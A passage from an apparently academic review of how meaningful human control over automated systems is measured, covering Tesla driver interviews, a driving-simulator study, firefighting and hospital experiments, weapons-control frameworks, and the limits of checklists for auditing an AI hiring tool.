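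Hindsight is a particular danger when the assessor starts from an accident. In the crash analysis, the car's failure to brake is the evidence that it did not track human reasons, but tracking depends on how a system responds across many situations, and a crash shows only one. Calvert and colleagues themselves note that an accident need not mean a loss of control and that attentive human drivers might have crashed too. To measure the effect of hindsight, a researcher could give twenty assessors the same description of a car as it was before a crash, tell only ten of them about the crash, and compare the two groups' scores. The scores would also show how closely assessors within each group agree.

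None of the Delft papers discussed here compares a score with what happened afterwards. To do so, researchers would first have to decide what a low score predicts. Calvert and colleagues warn that gaps in control can lead to accidents, but a tracing score more directly concerns whether anyone can answer for an accident. A car could crash rarely and still leave victims with nobody to hold responsible. It might therefore be better to test whether low-scoring systems later produce more disputes about who was to blame. Santoni de Sio and colleagues list the connection between responsibility and road safety as a subject for future research.

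### Scoring the interview tool

The Delft examples all concern cars and trucks, but the cascade's questions would also suit the interview tool. The documents support some answers much better than others. The access settings show who can overturn a rejection, and the log shows how long each reviewer had. An assessor could reasonably give the reviewer a 1 for C on engineering jobs, because the scores are unexplained and the reviewer lacks engineering experience.

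For D, the assessor would have little more than signatures and job descriptions, which show only who is supposed to feel responsible. The crash analysis had the same weakness, since it inferred the designers' attitude from company disclaimers and the drivers' attitude from what drivers ought to know. An assessor without better evidence should leave D blank, because a guess of 4 could hide the gap the method is meant to find.

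## Measuring control through interviews, questionnaires and behaviour

An assessor who has only signatures and job descriptions could ask the people concerned whether they feel responsible for a system and able to control it. A few researchers have done this, and some also recorded what those people did. The answers do not always match the recorded behaviour, because people's sense of control can differ from the control they have.

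### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana analysed 99 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system or a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, both of which require constant supervision. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average and came from earlier research into why drivers disengage automation, so the interviewers didn't ask directly about meaningful human control. They took place in 2023 or earlier and describe software that Tesla has since changed.

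The researchers found most participants through Tesla groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the test version's users partly by their safety scores. The sample therefore probably contains a larger share of enthusiasts and careful drivers than the general public does.

The transcripts run to about 1.2 million words. Software searched them for places where a driving task, such as braking, came up within about 20 words of a term for safety or trust. (As printed, the search could never find anything, because it demands more matches than there are search terms, so the real program must have differed.) Suryana then judged whether the car in each passage had tracked the driver's reasons, and discussed these judgements with co-authors. Adding up the results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane gives these totals:

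| What the driver expressed | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Every passage about feeling unsafe described a failure of tracking, but so did about a quarter of the passages about feeling safe. A regulator who looked for failures only where drivers felt unsafe would have missed 13 of 50. Some drivers felt safe because they could take over easily. One of them, whose sense of safety came more from vigilance than from the car, kept a foot on the accelerator nearly all the time to override sudden braking.

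The 37 out of 37 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both judgements came from the same passage. If a driver complains that the car's braking felt unsafe, it is hard to judge from that complaint that the car braked as the driver wanted.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. One driver said the car moved into a lane that did not look faster but was ten seconds later. The analysis counts this as a failure of tracking, presumably because the driver had not expected it. But if the driver's reason for changing lanes was to get ahead, the car served that reason better than the driver would have. The dissertation's next chapter goes further and replaces "reasons" with "expectations" throughout. That makes interviews easier to code, but it would count an unexpected move as a failure even when it served the driver's reasons better.

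### Safety features and the driver's role

That next chapter uses the same interviews to examine four safety features. Suryana checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla's website describes, and whether the driver felt safe with it and trusted it. For lane-departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring, both were true in more than 80% of the passages. Results for automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were mixed. One driver said emergency braking had prevented a collision when they had not seen another car stop suddenly. Others described cars that braked for no reason, and one had to steer around a piece of wood that the car had not detected.

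Drivers were sometimes unhappy with a feature that worked as described, and an engineer who checked the car against its specification would have found no fault. One car braked and sounded a collision warning for a vehicle that was turning about 200 metres ahead, and another kept to its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles.

In this second analysis, no driver felt positive about a feature that had failed, whereas the first found 13 passages in which drivers felt safe despite a failure. The two analyses covered different passages, but they also judged the car by different standards, the first by what the driver wanted and the second by what the manufacturer had promised. Whether drivers notice failures of tracking therefore depends partly on whose reasons the researcher chooses as the standard.

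Suryana took three criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions to drivers. Drivers should stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel ("knowledge"), be ready to correct the car ("capability"), and accept responsibility for it ("moral awareness"). Drivers were formally aware that they had to supervise, but trust made some of them complacent, so they did not always do so. How well drivers followed the rules also varied with their confidence and with which of the two systems they were using.

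Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. The dissertation acknowledges that this was predictable, because Tesla gives drivers all the formal responsibility while keeping the car's decision-making opaque. Alongside the dissertation, Suryana defended the proposition that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". The interviews are more useful for finding where control is weak than for deciding whether the systems fully meet the requirements.

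The tracing criteria have two weaknesses. First, keeping both hands on the wheel does not show what a driver knows. A driver may do so without knowing that low sun may blind a camera, or may know this and still let go. Second, the criteria test whether drivers fill the role that Tesla has assigned to them. Tracing requires only one person with the proper understanding, and that person could work for Tesla, but nobody interviewed the company's engineers or managers.

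### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues recorded how drivers steered and asked them about their experience immediately after each drive. The 24 participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a force-feedback steering wheel.

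Each drive lasted about 103 seconds on a two-lane rural road. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, despite oncoming traffic. Participants could steer but not brake or accelerate. After one manual drive, they completed four drives with shared steering, where driver and automation turn the wheel together, and four with traded steering, where a light push on the wheel switches the automation off until the driver lets go.

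In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and would hit them if the driver did nothing. The researchers had told participants that the automation was still in development and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five of them came from the four properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues:

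| Property | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Compatible representations | The car understood my intentions; I understood the car's behaviour; we were working towards the same goal |
| Ability and authority | I had sufficient control |
| Links to responsible people | I felt responsible for the driving task |

The other two statements were about safety and trust. The researchers left out the moral operational design domain because it was the same for both ways of steering. They acknowledge that their question about responsibility covers only awareness (the forward link), not traceability (the backward link).

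### Differences between shared and traded steering

George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the two modes and found four of them. With shared steering, drivers reacted faster to the failure, took over more often, needed less force and stayed further from a collision. The modes did not differ significantly in how much driver and automation steered against each other, how often drivers reversed the wheel, how smoothly the car moved or how far it departed from its programmed path.

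The differences in reaction time and number of takeovers were by far the largest, at more than 1.3 standard deviations each, but the researchers defined both measures differently for each mode. They counted a reaction or takeover when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's in shared steering, but when the driver's push gave the driver full control in traded steering. Some of the difference may come from these definitions. The evidence on force and distance from a collision is more reliable because the researchers defined those measures the same way in both modes, but the differences were smaller, at 0.57 and 0.35 standard deviations.

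Participants also rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers had made no predictions about these ratings and treat the comparison as exploratory. They also note that their versions of the two modes were deliberately simple. The traded version, for example, had no alarm and no request to take over. The results are therefore a poor guide to how better designs of the two modes would compare.

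### Feeling understood by a fixed program

The researchers also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, but found evidence for only one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34).

With 15 tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 54% if no links exist and the tests are independent. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a limit of 0.0033. The result on steering conflict has a p-value of 0.001, which is below this limit. It also fits the written comments of some participants, who said that strong resistance from the wheel made them feel misunderstood.

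The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand and, apart from giving way to force on the wheel, did nothing to detect what a particular driver wanted. Some participants nevertheless credited it with anticipating their intentions. When the recorded path happened to match a driver's plans, the driver had little reason to push against the wheel and could mistake the match for understanding.

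This matters because the statement was supposed to provide evidence of compatible representations, and the car had no representation of the driver at all. A manufacturer could therefore improve its score by making the wheel softer, without changing what the car responds to. George and colleagues make the same observation but conclude, more optimistically, that careful tuning may be enough to create a feeling of mutual understanding. That may be good advice for making a car pleasant to drive, but it gives anyone assessing control reason to distrust the rating. A paired-case test would quickly reveal the problem. If the researchers asked a driver to overtake early in one drive and late in the next, the automation would attempt the same manoeuvre both times.

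Low conflict is also ambiguous because a driver who has fallen asleep does not steer against the automation either. And conflict is sometimes necessary, as it was when the car headed for the motorcyclist.

### Slow reactions and a strong sense of control

The researchers expected drivers who reacted quickly to the failure to feel more in control, but slower drivers tended to give higher ratings for control. The slope was 0.24, and its p-value of 0.014 would not pass the stricter limit, so a larger experiment should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

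One possible explanation is complacency, in which drivers who feel in control pay less attention and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. Their objection is weakened by the fact that their statistical model already accounts for the mode, so the slope describes differences among drives in the same mode. Suppose a driver reacts after 0.8 and 1.0 seconds in two shared drives and rates control at 7 and 8, then reacts after 1.8 and 2.0 seconds in two traded drives and rates it at 5 and 6. Shared steering has the faster reactions and the higher ratings, yet within each mode the driver feels more in control on the slower drive, which complacency could explain.

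The researchers' other explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like control. A driver who nudges the wheel early may hardly notice the correction, while one who turns it sharply at the last moment knows they have saved a motorcyclist. On either explanation, a team that tried to maximize felt control could end up with drivers who intervene later.

Felt responsibility has a similar problem. Participants rated it highly in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they were responsible. Yet they could not brake, which is the first thing most drivers would do if a car steered towards a motorcyclist. People can evidently accept responsibility for more than they can control, so a high rating does not show that it would be fair to blame them.

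Some participants also felt more responsible because they did not trust the car, and less responsible on straight or quiet stretches of road. Suryana argues that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly perceive the situation as potentially dangerous. If that is true, drivers will feel less responsible as cars get better, and a manufacturer could raise the score by making its car seem more dangerous. George and colleagues note that a greater need for intervention may conflict with safety.

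Many of these explanations come from the drivers' written comments, which are useful for suggesting ideas but not for counting. Two researchers checked the comments for 57 factors that might affect people's sense of control and agreed on 38 of them, or 67%. Given how often each researcher marked factors as present, they would have agreed on 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level, was therefore −0.20. The researchers argue that kappa is misleading here because the two never agreed that a factor was absent, and they prefer another measure, which gave 0.54. They settled their disagreements by discussion and kept 47 factors.

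The experiment had 24 participants, who were similar to one another, so it could also have missed real links between behaviour and perception. The 13 predictions without a significant result therefore remain open. George and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of a method, and suggest that manufacturers could eventually submit such results to regulators when they seek approval for a car. That seems premature while only one of the 15 predicted links has any support.

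### A control score for firefighting robots

Researchers have also measured control outside driving. In 2024, Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts to work out how to evaluate control over a firefighting robot. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes the resulting method as a measure of tracing, so the method does not show whether the robot tracks anyone's reasons.

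Verhagen and colleagues then used the method in the experiment with 72 people and two simulated robots, one of which passed on far more decisions than the other. They measured five things for each person and robot:

| Measure | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Felt control | Seven questions, including some on time pressure |
| Knowledge of the situation | Multiple-choice questions during the task |
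| Knowledge of the robot | Multiple-choice questions during the task |
| Quality of interventions | Log of which decisions the person took over or gave back |
| Sense of moral responsibility | Two questions |

They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the overall score, adapting the evaluation cascade developed for cars. Because all five measures describe the same person, this version, unlike the original, cannot combine one person's knowledge with another's sense of responsibility.

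The score was significantly higher with the less autonomous robot. Participants also agreed with that robot's division of decisions more often and trusted it more on moral matters, but their trust in its competence was not significantly higher. Of the 38 people who noticed that the robots differed, 22 preferred the less autonomous one and 11 preferred the more autonomous one.

The scoring made this result more likely. The researchers treated 4.2 on their scale of moral sensitivity as the point above which a person should decide, because respondents in an earlier survey of 54 people became uncomfortable with a robot deciding at about that level. The less autonomous robot passed every decision above 3.5 to the participant, so a participant who never pressed a button made no mistakes on the intervention measure. The more autonomous robot kept decisions up to 5.0, and each one between 4.2 and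 5.0 that the participant left with it counted as a missed intervention. The intervention measure was the lowest of the five in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1% with the less autonomous one. The scoring is defensible, since a robot that keeps too many decisions does give its supervisor more to catch, but part of the difference in control follows from the choice of 4.2 as the threshold.

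Like the original cascade, the score depends on the assumption that its measures share a scale. Answering six of eight questions correctly counts as 0.75, and so does an average of 4 on a five-point questionnaire. Knowledge of the robot was the lowest measure in 39% of cases. People may not have understood the robot, or the questions may have been hard. Easier questions would make another measure the lowest more often without giving anyone more control.

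### Three kinds of control in a simulated hospital

Van den Bosch and colleagues measured control in the pandemic experiment, in which 21 people acted as doctors and allocated scarce beds. They distinguish subjective control (whether people feel in control), normative control (whether decisions follow official guidelines) and moral control (whether decisions follow the person's own values). The measure of moral control failed because participants' stated values were unrelated to their decisions. The results for subjective and normative control differed from each other.

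Like the health professionals in the earlier experiment, participants worked alone and with three kinds of agent. Their ratings of control and their satisfaction with the decisions did not differ significantly between the four arrangements. Compliance with the guidelines did differ, and was highest when participants shared the patients with the agent, second highest when the agent advised them, and lower when they worked alone or the agent decided everything.

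The researchers nevertheless conclude that their subjective measures can detect differences in control. The differences they found were in how much people liked the task, how believable it seemed and how heavily the moral choices weighed on them, none of which is a feeling of control. The experiment had so few participants that it may have missed a difference in felt control.

Satisfaction is a doubtful measure of control. One statement was that "my decisions have resulted in a good distribution of care among all patients". The researchers point out that someone could agree with this even if they had little or no influence on what the agent did. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose a similar measure, asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate. This could show that a system's behaviour fits people's values, but people can also be satisfied with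 behaviour they did not control.

Compliance has the opposite weakness, because a team can follow the guidelines without anyone controlling it. The agents applied the guidelines through a formula, so a participant who accepted all the advice without thinking could have scored well. Someone who thought ahead might have scored badly, because an ambulance nurse with over 20 years of experience had judged which decisions complied one patient at a time, without knowing how many beds were free. Some participants seem to have sent a severely ill but fit patient to an ordinary ward to save an intensive care bed for someone worse off. The scoring could count that as a violation, even if it served the purpose of the guidelines.

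### Testing whether felt control matches actual control

Actual control depends on what would happen if the person tried to change the outcome, so an experimenter can test it by asking people to try. Suppose the experimenter makes 20 requests at unexpected moments, such as "Stay behind the next lorry instead of overtaking it", and the driver carries out 14 of them in time. A driver who rates their control at 9 out of 10 is then probably overconfident, while one who rates it at 3 has more control than they think.

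People who overestimate their control may stop checking, like the Tesla drivers whose trust made them complacent. People who underestimate it may not step in when they could have prevented harm, and may sincerely deny responsibility afterwards. Felt control is therefore worth measuring, but it is unreliable, so actual control needs to be measured too.

### Why behaviour cannot establish tracing

Suryana concludes from the interviews and the simulator experiment that telemetry, the data a vehicle records about its movements and the driver's actions, can capture aspects of tracking in specific events, but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". For tracking, the recordings show when the driver's actions conflicted with the car's, how strong the conflict was and whether the car yielded. They do not show which action had the better reason behind it, and they leave out the reasons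 of everyone outside the car.

Tracing depends on what a person understands, and people with different understandings can behave in the same way. Suppose two drivers both steer away from the motorcyclist after 0.9 seconds. One knows that the car sometimes fails to detect motorcycles and that she would have to answer for a crash. The other thinks the car is infallible, has never considered who would be to blame, and swerved by reflex. Only the first driver meets the tracing condition, even though their steering data could be identical.

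The simulator data are consistent with this but do not prove it. Neither the number of takeovers nor the distance from the programmed path predicted how responsible drivers felt. But nearly all drivers felt responsible, which left little variation to predict, and a larger experiment might find a link. Even a strong link would not remove the problem, because it would describe what is typical of drivers, while tracing concerns whether a particular person understood.

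The firefighting experiment illustrates this better. The log recorded the same action whenever a participant took a decision away from a robot, but the 22 participants interviewed gave different reasons. Some doubted that the robot was capable enough or would choose as they would. Others thought that people should make such decisions however capable the robot was. The second group showed the moral awareness that tracing requires, and the researchers could not have identified this from the log.

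Behaviour can still be evidence that the tracing condition was not met. If a camera shows that a driver was looking away from the road just before a crash, the driver lacked the capacity to control the car, whatever they say in a questionnaire. Telemetry is therefore better at showing that someone lacked the capacity for control than at showing that they had the understanding tracing requires.

### Choosing and checking the instruments

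The main instruments have different strengths:

| Instrument | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether people feel in control, understood or responsible, in a form that is easy to compare | Whether they are right |
| Interview | Why people intervened or held back, and who they think must answer for the outcome | How common this is, and what people have forgotten or would rather not admit |
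| Telemetry or log | When person and system disagreed, how quickly the person acted, and whether it had any effect | What the person understood |
| Test of situation awareness | Whether the person knows what is happening and what the system will do next | Whether the person can use that knowledge in time |

For the interview-scoring tool, an assessor could use all four methods on the same reviewers. The log would show how long the reviewers spent on each file and whether an overturned rejection led to an interview. During the work, the assessor could occasionally hide the screen and ask a reviewer what the current candidate had said and what the tool would recommend. A short questionnaire at the end of the day would record how much control the reviewers felt they had. In an interview, the assessor could choose two or three rejections from the log and ask the reviewer why they confirmed them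 and who would have to explain them to the candidate.

Before relying on the questionnaire, the assessor should check that its scores change with how much control people have. The simulator experiment included a similar check by accident, when drivers rated how well a fixed program understood them. An employer could run one deliberately in a training session with invented candidates. Half the reviewers would use the normal tool, and the other half would use a version in which their decisions have no effect on who gets an interview. The employer would tell the second group about this afterwards. If the first group rated their control at 7.8 on average and the second at 7.6, the questionnaire would probably be measuring how pleasant the tool is to use.

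The reviewers would need to see who gets an interview, because otherwise the second group could not notice that anything was wrong. In many companies, reviewers may never see the outcome, so their ratings would stay the same even if the real tool had stopped carrying out their decisions.

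## Whether passing a checklist shows meaningful control

An employer with requirements, logs and test results for its interview-scoring tool will probably want to put them in a checklist, and so will a regulator who has to inspect fifty such employers. Researchers disagree about what a completed checklist would prove. Some have written checklists, mostly for weapons, while others think these can make people confident in control that nobody has.

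### The case for a list

Without an agreed definition of meaningful human control, almost no claim about it can be shown to be false. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) makes this point about the claim that human control over weapons ensures compliance with the laws of war.

A list also has practical advantages. Instructors can teach it to commanders, buyers can compare two products against it, and auditors can check one item at a time. A regulator who wants to fine a company can name the item the company failed. If the company had only a general duty to keep people in control, its lawyers could argue for years about what that duty required.

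Writing a list can also show how much people already agree on. Kwik collected what governments, campaigners and scholars said between 2013 and 2021 about control over weapons. Most of their requirements were compatible. The only requirement that some sources actively opposed was for a person to keep a live connection to the weapon.

### Kwik's five elements

Kwik sorted these requirements into five elements. They apply to the person who decides to use the weapon, whom Kwik calls the deployer:

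1. Awareness: the deployer understands the weapon, the place where it will operate and how each will affect the other, including how the enemy might interfere.
2. Weaponeering: the deployer decides whether this weapon is suitable, and can refuse to use it.
3. Context control: the deployer limits the targets, the area and the time, or has someone supervise the weapon over a live link.
4. Predictability: the deployer can foresee the likely results.
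5. Accountability: others can fairly hold the deployer responsible for those results.

The last two follow from the others, so they are goals rather than steps a deployer can carry out. Kwik argues that this closes the responsibility gap. Awareness and predictability give the deployer the knowledge that fair blame requires, and the choice of weapon and limits connects the deployer to the outcome. A deployer who knew that a weapon was unsuitable and launched it anyway could not blame the machine.

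Some elements can also make up for others. A commander who does not fully understand an advanced weapon can restrict it to a smaller area or a shorter time. A form with five separate boxes would miss this, because whether one answer is good enough depends on another.

Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it. The framework therefore summarizes what people think control requires, and Kwik did not test whether commanders who follow it have more control. Kwik also leaves the thresholds for later, such as how much a commander must know about the target area. Calvert objects that the framework concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon. The framework actually centres on the deployer, but it does leave out designers and governments, because Kwik deliberately covers only the period when the weapon is in use.

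### Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, think that no single rule suits every weapon. They want people to do three jobs: prevent a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, ensure that someone is legally responsible, and make the decisions about life and death, so that no machine makes them. They then examine three policies that would treat all weapons alike, and reject each as a general solution:

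| Policy | What it allows | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed autonomy | People set the targets, area and time beforehand, and the weapon does the rest | Civilians may enter the area after launch |
| Denied autonomy | The weapon never selects and attacks targets by itself | It would rule out defences against incoming missiles that hardly anyone considers unethical |
| Supervised autonomy | The weapon selects and attacks targets, and a person can stop it | Fast weapons leave no time to intervene, and people trust a machine too much when they can only override it |

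One proposal uses if-then rules to match the level of human control to the situation. The "if" part of each rule describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part states what people must do. For example, if a system only shoots down missiles and operates in a predictable setting, a supervisor who can stop it is enough. If no rule applies, a person must choose each target, and states would have to agree on every exception to this default.

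This default is the opposite of the care robot software's, which treated any situation without a rule as acceptable. It is much safer, but it depends on people correctly judging whether the "if" part holds. A stretch of open sea that is predictable in the morning may be full of fishing boats by noon.

### Certification instead of control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019) proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that people in combat often have too little time and too much information to exercise real control. In 1994, American pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

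Cummings proposes that senior people certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, though nobody would certify the people who approve targets. The weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove that it identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. Cummings would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

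Cummings thinks cruise missiles aimed at buildings and other well-mapped targets already meet this standard. She wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test weapons aimed at moving targets for possible errors. Her examples included software that misidentified a school bus lying on its side. Better software may well recognize the bus, but testers would still have to anticipate whatever else the software might encounter on a battlefield.

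One of Cummings's own cases shows how certification can fail. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because faulty maps had led planners to the wrong building. The planners had time to check, and their review process should have caught the mistake. She replies that it was at least clear who was accountable for this kind of mistake. That is an advantage, and it suggests that the first part of her proposal is a form of prior control rather than an alternative to control.

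The three approaches can give different answers about the same weapon, so any claim that a weapon passed should name the test used. The Harpy NG is an Israeli munition that patrols an area for hours, looking for enemy radars to attack. Kwik's framework might allow it if the deployer knew the area well and kept the flight short, unless a live link is compulsory. Amoroso and Tamburrini use it to show what is wrong with boxed autonomy. For Cummings, the answer would depend on whether the maker could prove that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than people.

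### What happened with surgical checklists

Unlike these proposals, surgical checklists are supported by evidence from use. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals in eight cities that introduced the World Health Organization's checklist, in which the surgical team confirms details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

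Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used such checklists. The hospitals reported very high use. The death rate was 0.71% before the checklists and 0.65% afterwards, which was not a statistically significant change. In an editorial on the results, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought many teams had probably not really used the list.

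Both were before-and-after studies, so other changes may have affected their results. Ontario's patients also started at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. Still, if Leape was right, the reports measured how often somebody had completed a form. AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake, because completed forms are the easiest evidence to collect.

### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

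Van Diggelen and colleagues write that designing for meaningful human control "cannot be captured in a simple checklist". They also reject a "waterfall" method, in which a team finishes each stage before starting the next. In their view, control emerges over time from how people and machines interact in a particular context, so a team has to keep revisiting its analysis and design.

The claim is about design, so a checklist may still be useful for inspection. A bridge inspector can use one to look for cracks, even though nobody can design a bridge from a checklist. The objection applies to inspection only if a system can pass every item and still fail as a whole.

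This can happen with the interview tool. Suppose a review must last at least six minutes, the vendor must explain every score, and the reviewer must have access to the full recording. The explanation takes four minutes to read and the recording lasts eight. The employer can meet all three requirements even if the reviewer stops after six minutes, which is too short to read the explanation and watch the whole recording. An auditor who checks each requirement separately would miss this problem.

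A checklist can also encourage people to do the minimum. To meet the requirement for explanations, the vendor could show the same vague paragraph about "communication style" for every rejected candidate. It would have less reason to do this if an auditor asked reviewers to use the explanations to find mistakes.

### Oversight that does not work

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. Some of the policies require "meaningful" oversight but set no standard for it. Green argues that the requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the person overseeing it.

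Governments still rely heavily on requirements for human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that such review is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI, both in the White House's national framework and in new state legislation.

The experiments on hiring and medical diagnosis described earlier support much of Green's argument, although in some cases people did correct a machine's mistakes. He proposes requiring more than a human reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification.

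A checklist could include these requirements too. Green's critique therefore applies much more to items that a company can satisfy by employing a reviewer than to items that require proof that the reviewer can do the job.

### What the control is for

Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can control AI in various ways, and that workable policies depend on classifying them carefully. Davidovic has also argued that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what they want it for. Common purposes include safety, dignity and responsibility, and each may need different institutions.

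In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, Robbins reaches a related conclusion by examining the phrase word by word. The "human" could be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected. The "control" could be over the training data, the inputs or the outputs. Robbins does not try to identify a single correct meaning.

This helps explain the disagreement about weapons. Cummings mainly wants fewer mistakes, so she would accept an autonomous weapon that reliably made fewer mistakes than people do. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want a person to decide whether someone dies, out of respect for the person who may be killed, and better accuracy would not meet that demand.

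For the interview tool, different purposes call for different evidence:

- If the purpose is to reduce wrong rejections, the employer should compare the error rate with and without reviewers. If the tool does better alone, this purpose is a reason to remove the reviewers.
- If the purpose is to have someone who can answer for each decision, an auditor should ask the head of recruitment to explain several rejections.
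- If the purpose is to respect candidates, someone should ask them whether they want a person to consider their answers, and check that this happens.

A checklist item that is good for one use of AI can be bad for another. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) applies meaningful human control to art made with generative AI, and argues that choosing the final version does not by itself make someone the author. The artist's reasons must shape the work as it develops, and they may change along the way. In hiring, however, a recruiter who changed the criteria halfway through the applications would treat some candidates unfairly.

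A list can also set the terms of a ban or offer guidance. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* notes that early campaigners used the term both as a test for prohibiting weapons and as a name for "a set of processes and rules". A ban needs minimum standards that a system either meets or fails, but guidance can include aims that no team will fully achieve.

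These arguments show that one list cannot serve every purpose, but a team can still write a good list for one purpose and state that purpose at the top. In the theory of tracking and tracing, the main purpose is already to keep people responsible for what a system does.

### A complete file and an idle review

Imagine a version of the interview tool with a document for each of the four properties. The example is invented, like the earlier ones.

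| Property | Document in the file | What an inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Moral operational design domain | A signed list of permitted and forbidden uses | Six of the last 40 vacancies were for jobs the list does not permit |
| Compatible representations | Training slides and an attendance sheet | Reviewers cannot say which kinds of answer the tool scores badly |
| Ability and authority | A job description that allows reviewers to overturn any rejection | Reviewers have two minutes per file |
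| Links to responsible people | A log with a name beside every decision | The people named think that somebody else must answer for it |

This employer would pass an audit that checked only whether the documents existed, but it would not satisfy Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who proposed the properties as features of the working system. The employer presents the documents as evidence that the system has these properties, but they are only evidence that the employer intended it to have them.

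Over ten weeks, the tool proposes 4,500 rejections and the reviewers overturn 27 of them, or 0.6%. Green is right that the number of overrides proves little by itself, even when it looks this bad. Some of the 27 overturned rejections may have been correct.

The auditor could find out by using the blind interviews suggested earlier. Suppose recruiters interview 200 of the candidates the tool proposes to reject, drawn at random before the reviewers see the files, and find that 20 should have gone on to the next round. That 10% rate suggests about 450 wrong rejections among the 4,500. Even if all 27 overturned rejections were among these, the reviewers caught only 6% of the mistakes.

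If the recruiters find only one suitable candidate among the 200, the estimate falls to about 22 wrong rejections, and the reviewers may have caught nearly all of them. The override rate is 0.6% in both cases. The second result is less conclusive because, with only one mistake in the sample, the true total could plausibly be over 100. The auditor should then plant errors to see whether the reviewers notice them.

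A better checklist would require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. It could replace "the employer has a review procedure" with "reviewers catch at least half of the wrong rejections in a random sample". Interviewing 200 applicants for half an hour each would take 100 hours, so few employers are likely to do this unless they have to.

Even the better list would have gaps. Reviewers might catch 90% of the mistakes while nobody accepts responsibility for the rest, so the auditor would also have to interview the people named in the log. The recruiters who judge the sample might share a prejudice with the tool. Someone would also have to choose and defend the threshold of "at least half". Passing this list would still be fairly good evidence of control, and an employer that failed it would know what to fix.

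### Making a pass harder to earn

A graded score would show that one employer is closer to the standard than another, so defenders of checklists could argue that it is fairer than a pass or fail. But if the grades are for documents, an employer can raise its score by writing longer ones. The employer in the table might get full marks for its list of permitted uses while ignoring that list for six vacancies.

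Independent testing is a better reply. An employer that chooses the sample and the tester can leave out difficult cases or switch testers until it gets a pass. The tester should therefore draw the sample, and the employer should have to publish every result, including failures. Cummings would place the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them, using international standards that do not yet exist. That is sensible because they have the most information, but they also have the most to gain from a pass.

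A pass also needs an expiry date. If the tool passed in January but proposes three times as many rejections by March, and no reviewers have been added, the January result is almost no evidence about the current review. The auditor's regular checks might come too late to catch this, so a substantial change in the workload, the pass mark or the type of vacancy should also trigger a new test.

Finally, the people who use the checklist must be able to conclude that nobody should use the system. Kwik considers refusal the most powerful form of control a commander has over any weapon, and Green wants agencies to consider whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. An employer that has already dismissed its recruiters will find this conclusion very hard to accept, so it should run the test while it can still screen applications by hand.

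If an auditor has passed all 60 tools submitted over three years, a regulator can't tell from that record whether the tools were all good or the auditor would pass any tool. The same problem arises with the reviewers who confirmed 4,473 of 4,500 rejections. The regulator could test the auditor by submitting a tool it knows is bad.
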